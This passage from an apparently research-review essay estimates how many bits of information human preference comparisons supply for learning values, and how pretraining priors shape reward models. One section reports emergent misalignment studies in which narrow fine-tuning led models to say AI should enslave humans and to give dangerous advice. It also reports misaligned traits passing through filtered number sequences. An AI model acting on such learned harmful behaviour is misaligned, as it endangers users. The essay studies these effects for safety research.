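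The theorem is also limited as an argument about learning values because it guarantees only that the learner will perform about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward. The algorithm also learns from demonstrations, each of which can carry much more than one bit, so the figures in the table can't be read as numbers of comparisons.

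### A test with pairwise comparisons

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes a test that uses comparisons. A researcher would collect answers to questions about values and track how well a learner predicts new answers as the number of comparisons grows. If values have $k$ dimensions, the improvement should slow down somewhere between on the order of $k\log k$ and $k^2$ comparisons. For 10 dimensions, Zarncke expects this at around 150 comparisons, which is close to the 80 to 150 labels we found for ten known attributes. For 1,000 dimensions, the improvement should continue for thousands of comparisons.

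An early slowdown would be good evidence that a few weights can predict most answers to those questions. It would not show that people have only a few values, because the questions might omit some values or fail to separate others, as with detail and length. The learner might also stop improving because it was built to fit the wrong kind of rule. A convincing test would have to include questions designed to separate attributes that usually go together and check predictions on unfamiliar cases.

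### Elephants and goodness

Commenters on the post mainly disputed whether a small number of dimensions makes values simple. One supporter cited emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained to write bad code also starts giving false medical advice and praising Hitler. A few directions in the model's internal activity, or even one, can often control this change. The supporter took this as a sign that such models represent morality in a very small space.

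The elephant objection is that such a direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept, so its setting would mean nothing to an alien who had never heard of elephants. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a related example of a model that stores a thousand animal concepts, including "elephant", in 50 dimensions. Their directions can overlap without causing much confusion because few of the animals come up at once. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't even show how many concepts the model has, let alone how hard they would be to explain.

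The supporter who proposed the 8-gigabyte ceiling also suggested scoring a wide range of possible actions by how good they are, then counting the factors needed to explain most of the variation. There might be only a few, perhaps fewer than ten.

A few factors may well explain most of the variation in how people score actions, but a summary limited to those factors could leave out values that matter greatly in rare cases. Suppose rudeness occurs in half of all actions and lowers their scores by 1, while cruelty occurs in one action in a thousand and lowers its score by 5. Cruelty then contributes only a tenth as much to the variance in scores as rudeness does. The summary could drop cruelty and still explain over 90% of the variance from these two causes.

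The commenter who raised the elephant objection also doubted that the genetic bottleneck was needed to explain any simplicity in human values, since learning algorithms that work well already favour simple solutions. A simple reward also doesn't guarantee simple values, because a brain can learn complicated values from complicated experience, just as an AI system can from complicated training data. Even the innate part of human values may not have a very short description. The discussion cites Byrnes's description of thousands of lines of pseudocode in the part of the brain that steers motivation. A thousand lines of 40 characters would come to 320,000 bits before compression, about ten times our upper estimate for Bai and colleagues' dataset.

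Zarncke replied that the claim concerned only the architecture of evolved agents with limited resources, which compress what they care about. Another reply granted that the amount of information needed to describe each dimension might be high, "but not arbitrarily high". These replies are compatible with values that have few weights but need long descriptions.

*Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* connects description length to the number of examples a learner needs. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and knows a list of candidate rewards, each of which specifies which answers are correct. The number of demonstrations the paper's method needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so with $2^b$ candidates it grows in proportion to $b$, the number of bits needed to pick one of them. A learner that already understands elephants and honesty can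 start from a much shorter list than an alien could.

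## What do existing preference datasets measure?

If both answers in every pair are equally honest, even a learner that understands honesty can't find out how much people value it. What a learner can infer from a dataset therefore depends on how the answers in each pair differ, as well as on the number of labels.

### Sizes and information budgets

Most public datasets of human comparisons contain tens or hundreds of thousands of labels. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 169,352 comparisons in the public version of HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues, and 27,172 in PRISM. PRISM comes from 1,500 people's conversations with language models, often about values and contentious topics. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also released their own dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries.

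Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, have cast over 3 million votes, according to its *Celebrating Community Impact*. The site's two largest public releases as of 2025 contain only about 240,000 votes. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar website run by the French government, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

The table multiplies these sizes by 0.20 to 0.36 bits per label, the range that agreement rates imply.

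| Dataset | Comparisons | Most bits it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 27,172 | 5,400 to 9,800 |
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 34,000 to 61,000 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 47,000 to 84,000 |
| LMArena's two releases | about 240,000 | 48,000 to 86,000 |
| compar:IA | over 250,000 | 50,000 to 90,000 |
| A million labels, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 200,000 to 360,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, because the labels carry overlapping information. They are also rough, partly because Community Alignment raters chose one answer out of four, and each such choice can carry up to two bits.

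The information budget for a million labels is 25 to 45 kilobytes, or 200,000 to 360,000 bits. At an accuracy of six degrees, weights on known attributes need about 3.3 bits each, so this budget could cover 60,000 to 108,000 attributes if their effects simply added up. A thousand attributes that interact in pairs would need 1.7 million bits, well over the budget.

Much larger datasets exist, but people did not make most of the judgments in the largest of them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Language models and reward models did most of the checking and relabelling, guided by a much smaller set of pairs that people had verified. A machine's label adds no new observation of a person, so multiplying 40 million by the information in one human judgment would greatly overstate how much the dataset can tell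 us about people. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) learned from only 82,000 pairs, some of them machine-made.

### What the choices depend on

A reward model can predict people's choices without showing what those choices depend on. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for finding this out and applies it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena and a collection of votes on Reddit comments. The paper leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, because correctness might otherwise have dominated the results.

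Their method starts with an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's describes how the two differ, but people can't read the result directly, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one had to pass every difference through 32 features, of which only about four could be active (nonzero) in an average pair. With so few active at once, each feature tends to represent one recognisable difference, such as emoji use. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of that quality.

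A language model then read five pairs in which a feature was strongly active and wrote a short description of the feature. To check the description, another language model applied it to 300 new pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

Finally, they used a regression to estimate how each feature relates to raters' choices:

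$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell).$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count, which the formula includes because raters often prefer longer answers. Among answers of similar length, a large positive $\beta_j$ means the feature is associated with being chosen, and a large negative one means it is associated with being rejected. Neither proves the feature caused the choice.

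On LMArena, only seven of the 22 features with reliable descriptions had a significant relationship with choices, but some of those relationships were strong. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19.

To see how well the 32 features together explain people's choices, Movva and colleagues used them all to predict the choices and compared the result with a reward model trained on the same data. They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"). If a rater chose answer A in one pair and answer B in another, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A better odds in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

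| Dataset | AUC from 32 features | AUC of reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

### Why 32 features are not 32 values

The researchers chose to use 32 features before training, so the number doesn't show that people's preferences have about 32 dimensions. They tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features and settled on 32 to balance covering many differences with keeping the descriptions clear and distinct, a choice they call "a judgment call". With 32 features, Community Alignment yielded 24 that didn't duplicate one another, and with 128 it yielded 72.

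Using more features did not improve predictions, which is good evidence that a few dozen features capture most of what this method can predict about choices in these datasets. But each dataset had its own autoencoder and list of features, so even as a count of the ways answers differ, 32 applies only within a single dataset.

The missing third of the reward model's gain has at least two sources. A regression on all 1,536 numbers, without the autoencoder, achieves 77% of the gain, so compressing the numbers into 32 features loses about 10 percentage points. The other 23 are missing even without compression. Some of them may reflect whether an answer suits its prompt, since the method looks only at the answers. When the researchers let the regression on HH-RLHF use interactions between prompt and answer, its AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674. A weighted sum of features also misses interactions between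 attributes.

The reward model also doesn't fully capture the raters' values. Some of what it misses is presumably rater error or disagreement, and a larger model did hardly any better on Community Alignment. Because rare but important values barely affect these scores, a high AUC doesn't mean that a dataset covers everything important.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish between a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways the two answers in a pair differ, and its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict which answer people choose. Measurable preferences depend only on the process that produced the answers, so a developer can examine them before collecting any labels.

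PRISM and Community Alignment show how much it matters how the answers are generated. Both gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. For PRISM, 21 language models answered independently, with some randomness in their choice of words. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to write several answers together that represented diverse values.

In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. On abortion, for example, one answer might give substantive information while the other declined to comment. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly constant and the content varied. Some answers mentioned the environment or social justice, and some offered practical steps while others suggested a change of mindset. The two datasets also had different raters, but that can't explain this contrast, because it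 is in the answers rather than in the raters' choices between them.

If a reward is a weighted sum of attributes, it is easy to see what happens to an attribute that never varies. The gap between the scores of two answers is

$$r(A)-r(B)=\sum_j w_j\,\big(x_j(A)-x_j(B)\big),$$

where $x_j$ is the amount of attribute $j$ in an answer and $w_j$ is its weight. If the two answers in every pair have the same amount of attribute $j$, its weight is always multiplied by zero, and a billion labels would reveal no more about it than one. A learner could do better only with outside knowledge, for example that people who value tradition in one respect usually value it in another. An attribute that varies in one pair out of 10,000 is hardly better off, because a million labels then include only 100 that bear on it, or 20 to 36 bits.

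### A test with the same prompts and different answers

Some people who tell a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain why the usual way of collecting answers can fail. If the model nearly always gives secular replies, raters rarely get to choose between the two.

A study compared people with language models along two axes that account for much of the variation in values around the world. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, each person chose among prepared answers to 20 everyday prompts. People in every country spread out widely along both axes. When 21 language models answered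 the same prompts in English, almost all their answers fell on the secular and self-expression side, which matched only 41% of people.

Sampling more answers from the same model did little to widen the range of values they expressed. A set of four independent answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time and one emphasising survival 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four answers that represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. The model could therefore write such answers but seldom did so by default.

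The researchers then tested whether this lack of variation prevents learning. They paired the prompts from PRISM with three sets of answers: the originals from 21 models, independent answers from one model, and deliberately varied answers from that model. For each of the four values at the ends of the axes, an AI judge labelled the answer that fitted the value better. The researchers trained models on these labels, and the same judge compared the trained models' answers with the untrained model's.

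Models fine-tuned on either set of independent answers won about half the time, close to chance, while models fine-tuned on the varied answers won about 70% to 90%. The judge made mistakes, but it applied the same standard throughout, so the difference came from the answers. This is strong evidence that a dataset can fail to teach a major value dimension even when every label is about that dimension.

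Adding variation doesn't guarantee a useful measurement. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found answers that recommended green web hosting to someone building a first website, or second-hand clothes to someone who wanted an elegant outfit. The raters were probably objecting more to irrelevant advice than to environmentalism, since three quarters of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise answers that mention sustainability, even when people ask about it.

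Preferences can also reverse from one dataset to another. LMArena's visitors voted against refusals, often because they wanted toxic content, whereas HH-RLHF's raters disliked answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix datasets, so such preferences can partly cancel out.

A small number of labels can have a large effect when the pairs do vary. In an experiment on the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. Those labels could carry at most 1,000 bits, but reversing them raised the reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) without harming its other abilities.

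### Principal components of a reward model

Another way to look for dimensions in preference data uses a reward model's internal representation of answers. The model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and its last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of those numbers. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected these lists for 550,000 pairs of answers, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and subtracted the rejected answer's list from the chosen one's. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a separate scoring rule.

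For a model that represents each answer with 2,048 numbers, the first component alone picked the better answer 73.5% of the time on a standard test, compared with 73.3% for a scoring rule trained on the same pairs. Other components did best at particular qualities, such as humour. Most of the strong components among the first 100 came before number 40, and combining more than 100 did not improve results further.

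So about 100 directions out of 2,048 were enough for these tests, but this is weak evidence of how many values people have, because the calculation makes almost no use of their choices. If $z$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, the components depend on the average of $zz^\top$ after centring. Swapping the two answers turns $z$ into $-z$ and leaves that product unchanged, so the analysis would find the same components if every rater had made the opposite choice. The components therefore describe how the answers differ, as represented by a model already trained on preferences.

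Part of the components' success also comes from how Luo and colleagues combined them. In one test, they used five examples of each quality, such as humour or scientific rigour, to set each component's weight. The weighted combination was right 90.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the single trained rule. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement didn't require the principal components.

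The researchers did not examine the components one by one, and they left open whether the last 100 are noise or "meaningful subtleties". A rare but important value could easily be among those 100. Components can also be hard to interpret. When Movva and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with principal components, only about five of 32 had reliable descriptions.

### Bits, redundancy or variation?

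Adding labels can stop helping long before a count of bits would predict. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to their training data and got no improvement over their starting model. In a separate run on 16 million filtered pairs, the first 1.8% (about 290,000) were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model. Similarly, *Auto-Rubric* (2025) reports that a language model could extract the criteria behind the choices in *HelpSteer3-Preference* from 1.5% of the data, and that the rest mostly repeated them.

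Bad labels, like redundancy, can make extra data useless. Liu and colleagues' model kept improving when they added filtered pairs. Human checking raised its average test score by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, search engines and other tools. Better labels therefore add information that more labels of the same quality may not. *WorldPM* (2025), which used about 15 million comparisons from public forums, found that more data made models better at spotting deceptive answers, but it found no such trend for subjective preferences.

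For values that most people share, lack of variation is the tightest of the three limits. A million labels could supply more than enough bits for thousands of known attributes, and better labels or less repetition would increase the number of useful bits. But none of this helps with an attribute that the pairs leave out. Changing the answers to PRISM's prompts did make such attributes learnable.

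A developer who wants to learn each person's values separately has little information to work with. The median rater made 19 comparisons for PRISM, which provide about 4 to 7 bits, and 67 for Community Alignment, which provide about 13 to 24 bits. Even if a choice among four answers provides twice as much information as a choice between two, the Community Alignment total rises only to 27 to 48 bits. Recording one person's scores on Schwartz's 19 values could take 49 bits.

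## What does pretraining supply, and can comparisons correct it?

A few dozen bits per person would be far too few to learn someone's values from scratch. But developers usually make a reward model from a base model, which has already learned from a huge amount of writing in which people praise honesty, complain about rudeness and argue about fairness. What it learned acts as a prior, and a good prior can replace a great many comparisons. If the prior is wrong, comparisons can correct it only where they bear on the mistake.

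### How a prior saves bits

Suppose exactly one of $2^{20}$ candidate value functions, a little over a million, is right. Each reliable answer to a well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining probability, so it doubles the probability of the right candidate. If that candidate starts with probability $p$, singling it out takes about $-\log_2 p$ such answers, each worth one bit.

| Prior probability of the right candidate | Bits needed | Labels needed |
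|---|---|---|
| $2^{-20}$ (all candidates equally likely) | 20 | 56 to 100 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 8 to 15 |
| $2^{-100}$ | 100 | 280 to 500 |

The label counts again assume 0.20 to 0.36 bits per label, with every label answering a fresh and balanced question.

Pretraining can favor one candidate without making the others much harder to identify. If it gives one candidate a probability of 1/8 and spreads the other 7/8 evenly, the learner needs 3 bits instead of 20 to identify the favored candidate, and about 20.2 to identify any other. But if it gives the correct candidate a probability of only $2^{-100}$, the learner needs five times as many bits as it would with a uniform prior, because the answers first have to overcome its confidence in the wrong candidates.

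The same arithmetic applies to concepts that a model already has. Suppose a base model has eight concepts that might explain raters' choices, such as honesty, confidence and agreement with the user, and all eight are equally likely. Three bits are then enough to pick out honesty. The network that learned the backflip had no such concepts beforehand.

The prior also settles whatever the comparisons leave open. For two candidates $V$ and $V'$ and a dataset $D$, Bayes' rule gives

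$$\frac{P(V\mid D)}{P(V'\mid D)}=\frac{P(V)}{P(V')}\times\frac{P(D\mid V)}{P(D\mid V')}.$$

If both candidates predict the same choices on every recorded pair, the last ratio is 1 and the learner's odds don't change. For example, if detail and length always change together in a dataset, how the learner rates long answers with little detail would depend entirely on its prior.

Training a neural network reaches some solutions more easily than others. This has a similar effect to assigning probabilities to a list of candidates, though the network doesn't carry out this calculation. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how many comparisons pretraining saves and how often it favors the wrong solution.

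### How little needs adding to a pretrained model

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, language models learn nearly everything they know in pretraining, and later training mostly brings it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this into a statement about description length. Write $C(T)$ for the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task $T$, and $C(T\mid\theta)$ for the length of the shortest one that can also use a model's weights $\theta$. The information that the model holds about the task is

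$$I(T;\theta)=C(T)-C(T\mid\theta).$$

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the second term. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs from compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Their pretrained models initially got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems right. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. They never got a 7-billion-parameter model with random weights and no pretraining above 1.1%.

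There are only about $2^{4,359}$ programs of this length or shorter. A learner that considered them all equally likely could therefore single out the right one with about 4,359 bits, or 12,000 to 22,000 labels. This is far from the billions of bits that it takes to write down a model's weights. (The count leaves out the search that found the program, and the code of standard software libraries.)

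Higher scores can require much longer programs. One smaller model, SmolLM3, reached its best maths score only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers trained it further, on data that included these maths problems, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved its score little. So the program length a pretrained model needs depends heavily on the score required. This matters for values because a system that gets 72% of hard moral choices right would reassure few people.

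### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning can also change a model greatly with little information. In each episode, the model writes a complete answer and then receives a reward. The AI company Thinking Machines estimates in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that policy gradient methods, the usual kind, absorb about one bit of information per episode.

The estimate follows from how these methods work. They make the whole answer more or less likely according to one number, the advantage, which is how far the reward was above or below average. Everything else in the update comes from the model's own answer, which contains no new information about the reward function $R$. Therefore

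$$I(\text{update};R\mid\text{history})\ \le\ H(\text{advantage}),$$

which is at most one bit if the advantage takes two values. A finer scale would allow more. Thinking Machines point out that other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract much more from an episode, and that a model that never earns any reward learns nothing at all.

In one experiment, Thinking Machines had a model attempt about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The company therefore expected that a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, would have enough room for everything the model learned. An adapter with 3 million weights did as well as retraining all 8 billion of the model's own.

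In RLHF, $R$ is the reward model, so these bits describe the reward model, not people. Running more episodes can't add information about human values beyond what the comparisons and the base models supplied.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller adapter. Each of its 13 numbers scales a fixed random change along directions that are already prominent in the model's weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 208 bits. Training them with reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions instead of rewards raised it to only 83%.

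The 208 bits are the size of the trained adapter, not the amount of information the model learned from. Training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, for a total of 90,000 rewarded episodes. Even so, the adapter has only $2^{208}$ possible settings, and one of them made this model much better at solving school maths problems.

The size of the improvement is less clear, because the starting score depends on the test set-up. In another of the paper's comparisons, the same untrained model starts at 88.2%, and training 13 numbers raises its score to 91.8%. Its average over six maths tests may be a fairer measure. That average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from retraining every weight. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They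 also note that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers.

People disagree about whether such training is inefficient. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses how little information it supplies. Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether it was right gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, and on the longest tasks it may get less than one bit per million tokens. It gets even less if it nearly always fails, because another failure is expected. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each attempt supplies about 0.01 bits on average. The Initiative suspects that models trained this way improve at the tasks their trainers chose without the wide, unplanned gains that came with pretraining.

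The opposing argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Predicting the next token teaches a model about everything in a text, including typos and the author's pet phrases, whereas every bit of reward is about success at the task. Morris and colleagues think this is probably why rewards worked better than written solutions in their small adapters. Over many attempts, the features that lead to success consistently coincide with reward, while the irrelevant ones cancel out. Written solutions don't mark which features matter, so training on them pushes the model to learn them all.

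The two sides agree on how many bits of information comparisons provide but disagree about what those bits can do. That depends on what the model already learned in pretraining. If it already solves a problem one time in five, training only has to make its successful attempts more frequent, whereas the same number of bits could never teach it English.

These results show that a little training can bring out a hard skill in a good base model. A maths problem has a right answer that a program can check, and a model that learns the wrong lesson from one problem will usually fail on another. The results don't show whether a few bits can also make a model act on the right values. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which a little training made models act on the wrong ones.

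### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It told a bored user to look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before the training, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about half the time. This is the emergent misalignment mentioned in the discussion of the low-dimensional bottleneck.

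The 6,000 examples fit at least two lessons, "put security holes in code" and "harm the user". None of them shows what to do outside programming, so they don't establish which lesson is meant. The model seems to have learned the broader one. When the researchers kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Those examples also fit the harmless lesson "do what the user asks".

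*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) supports this reading. Models can learn the narrow lesson without the general one, but the general one is measurably more stable and more efficient, which is roughly what it means for a network's prior to favour it. Experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict them, so researchers can't yet tell in advance what a model's prior will favour.

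The effect doesn't depend on the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which they prompted with questions embedded in the code of a web application so that it would answer. The effect doesn't depend on written examples either, since Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced it with reinforcement learning in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues needed only one adapter of the smallest standard kind, and found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

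Even training data that looks meaningless can make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

Emergent misalignment is better evidence about narrow training signals than about small ones. Thinking Machines estimated that typical language data contains around one bit per token, so 6,000 pieces of code, each many tokens long, can contain far more than 6,000 bits. The pieces of code are also demonstrations rather than comparisons.

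Several 2026 papers question how general the effect is. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it spreads unevenly and that the original model's internal activity largely predicts where. They used that activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data. The retrained model tended to give worse answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how bad the answers were across 12 combinations of models and datasets. That correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the model that gave the best results.

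Li and colleagues also found that presenting the same content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment on average. They found no single "misalignment direction" that all the retrained models share. In one test, removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model behave worse. This weakens one *Bottleneck* commenter's suggestion that such models represent all of morality along one or a few directions.

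Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give a more moderate estimate. A model's internal activity before the narrow training predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well it behaved on different questions afterwards. They point out that training the same model on different narrow datasets gave noticeably different results, which would not happen if the prior determined everything. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is brittle. A few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

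These papers are all consistent with the view that narrow training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of the training. They suggest that how far the change spreads depends on how the base model groups situations and on the form of the data. The same should apply to preference comparisons, which also cover a narrow range of situations and leave the model to generalize to the rest.

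### Love and freedom

The most direct evidence about reward models comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They tested ten highly ranked public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. Half of the 54 prompts were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the other half asked for the worst thing. Each reward model scored a long list of single words as answers.

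The words came from dictionaries in which psychologists had sorted them by the values they express. Christian and colleagues focused on agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". They ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of the two groups.

When the question was about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if the scores reflect what the models treat as good. The effect was medium-sized. On average, the ten top-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency. The Llama-based models also had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, with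 averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

Christian and colleagues also tested the five moral foundations. As answers to the positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama-based models did, and Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family of models ranked the words higher both times, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

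Public reward models with different base models also differ in other ways, such as size. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the base models, and found it in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assigned to the words as answers, both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.

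They then used a formula from RLHF to compare whole vocabularies. In RLHF, developers usually discourage the assistant from moving far from the model it started as. If training works perfectly, the odds between two answers become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B)}\times e^{\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of an answer, $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. The formula has the same shape as Bayes' rule. If the reward model scores two answers equally, the assistant keeps the base model's odds between them, so a base model can influence an assistant directly as well as through the reward model.

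Christian and colleagues used the formula in reverse to calculate what reward would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model. They based the calculation on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to words that at least one of them was likely to use. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" had the lowest, apart from a formatting mark. They compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size.

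### Training on the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from reward models they then trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and gave both the same comparisons and training settings. They used one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another.

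In the run on 77,000 pairs, the difference between the two models was widest at the start. Training raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's scores for communion words such as "families", so the comparisons were bringing the two models closer together. But their rankings settled after about a third of the training, with a gap still between them.

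Across the separate runs, larger datasets left smaller gaps, and the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues conclude that mitigating the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more. That threshold is rough, because only one of their dataset sizes was above it.

Two public reward models from another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on a much larger dataset of more than 630,000 comparisons. The team used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its biases. The result shows that the training method matters, but not that 630,000 comparisons would be too few with ordinary training.

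In an exploratory test, a reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one and was harder to change. Its gap with the others did not narrow during training, may have widened, and was still present after 106,000 comparisons.

Christian and colleagues list several limits. They studied two value dimensions closely, and correcting many at once may take more data. Their own reward models were small, and most of their tests used single words, although earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. They also don't know how the values pass from the base model to the reward model.

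The gap also measures only the distance between the two reward models, not the distance between either model and the raters. If both models learned from the same choices and still disagree, the choices can't have determined the answer, and at least one model must differ from what the raters would say. The experiment doesn't show which one, and two models that agree could both be wrong.

### Why 100,000 comparisons were barely enough

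In terms of information, the correction should have taken only 9 to 17 labels, enough to supply the 3.3 bits needed to find the balance between two known values to within about six degrees. A dataset of 100,000 labels could supply at most 20,000 to 36,000 bits. The reward models needed thousands of times as many labels as this calculation suggests, so the difficulty was not a lack of total information in the dataset.

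The most likely explanation is that very few pairs involved a choice between agency and communion. Raters mostly compare answers to practical requests, and both answers will usually treat freedom and love similarly. Under Bayes' rule, such comparisons leave the prior unchanged. Inefficient training may also have contributed, since a reward model can fit its data well without changing how it scores a one-word answer to an odd question.

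Training aimed directly at the question works much faster. To check their method, Christian and colleagues gave a small Gemma model 360 examples in which the answer to a question about the greatest thing was a word like "obedience", "hierarchy" or "tradition". For every test prompt, including phrasings it hadn't seen, the model then answered with one of the ten words they had chosen. The examples were demonstrations, repeated 50 times, and may have taught a habit of speech rather than a value. Still, these 360 examples moved the model's answers further than tens of thousands of general comparisons moved the reward models' scores. The 1,000 reversed refusal labels in Movva and colleagues' experiment had a similarly large effect for their number.

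Comparisons can correct what a reward model inherits from pretraining if the pairs vary in the relevant respect and a developer knows to include them. The second condition is harder to meet. Nobody intended Llama to favour freedom or Gemma to favour love, and researchers found the difference only by scoring thousands of words that no ordinary user would send as an answer.

### Representing values and following them

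A better base model might not solve the problem, because a model can represent human values accurately without having a reward that follows them. Representing them means being able to tell what people would approve of, while a reward follows them only if it gives those things higher scores. For example, a model that can recognise both honesty and flattery could be trained to score either one highly.

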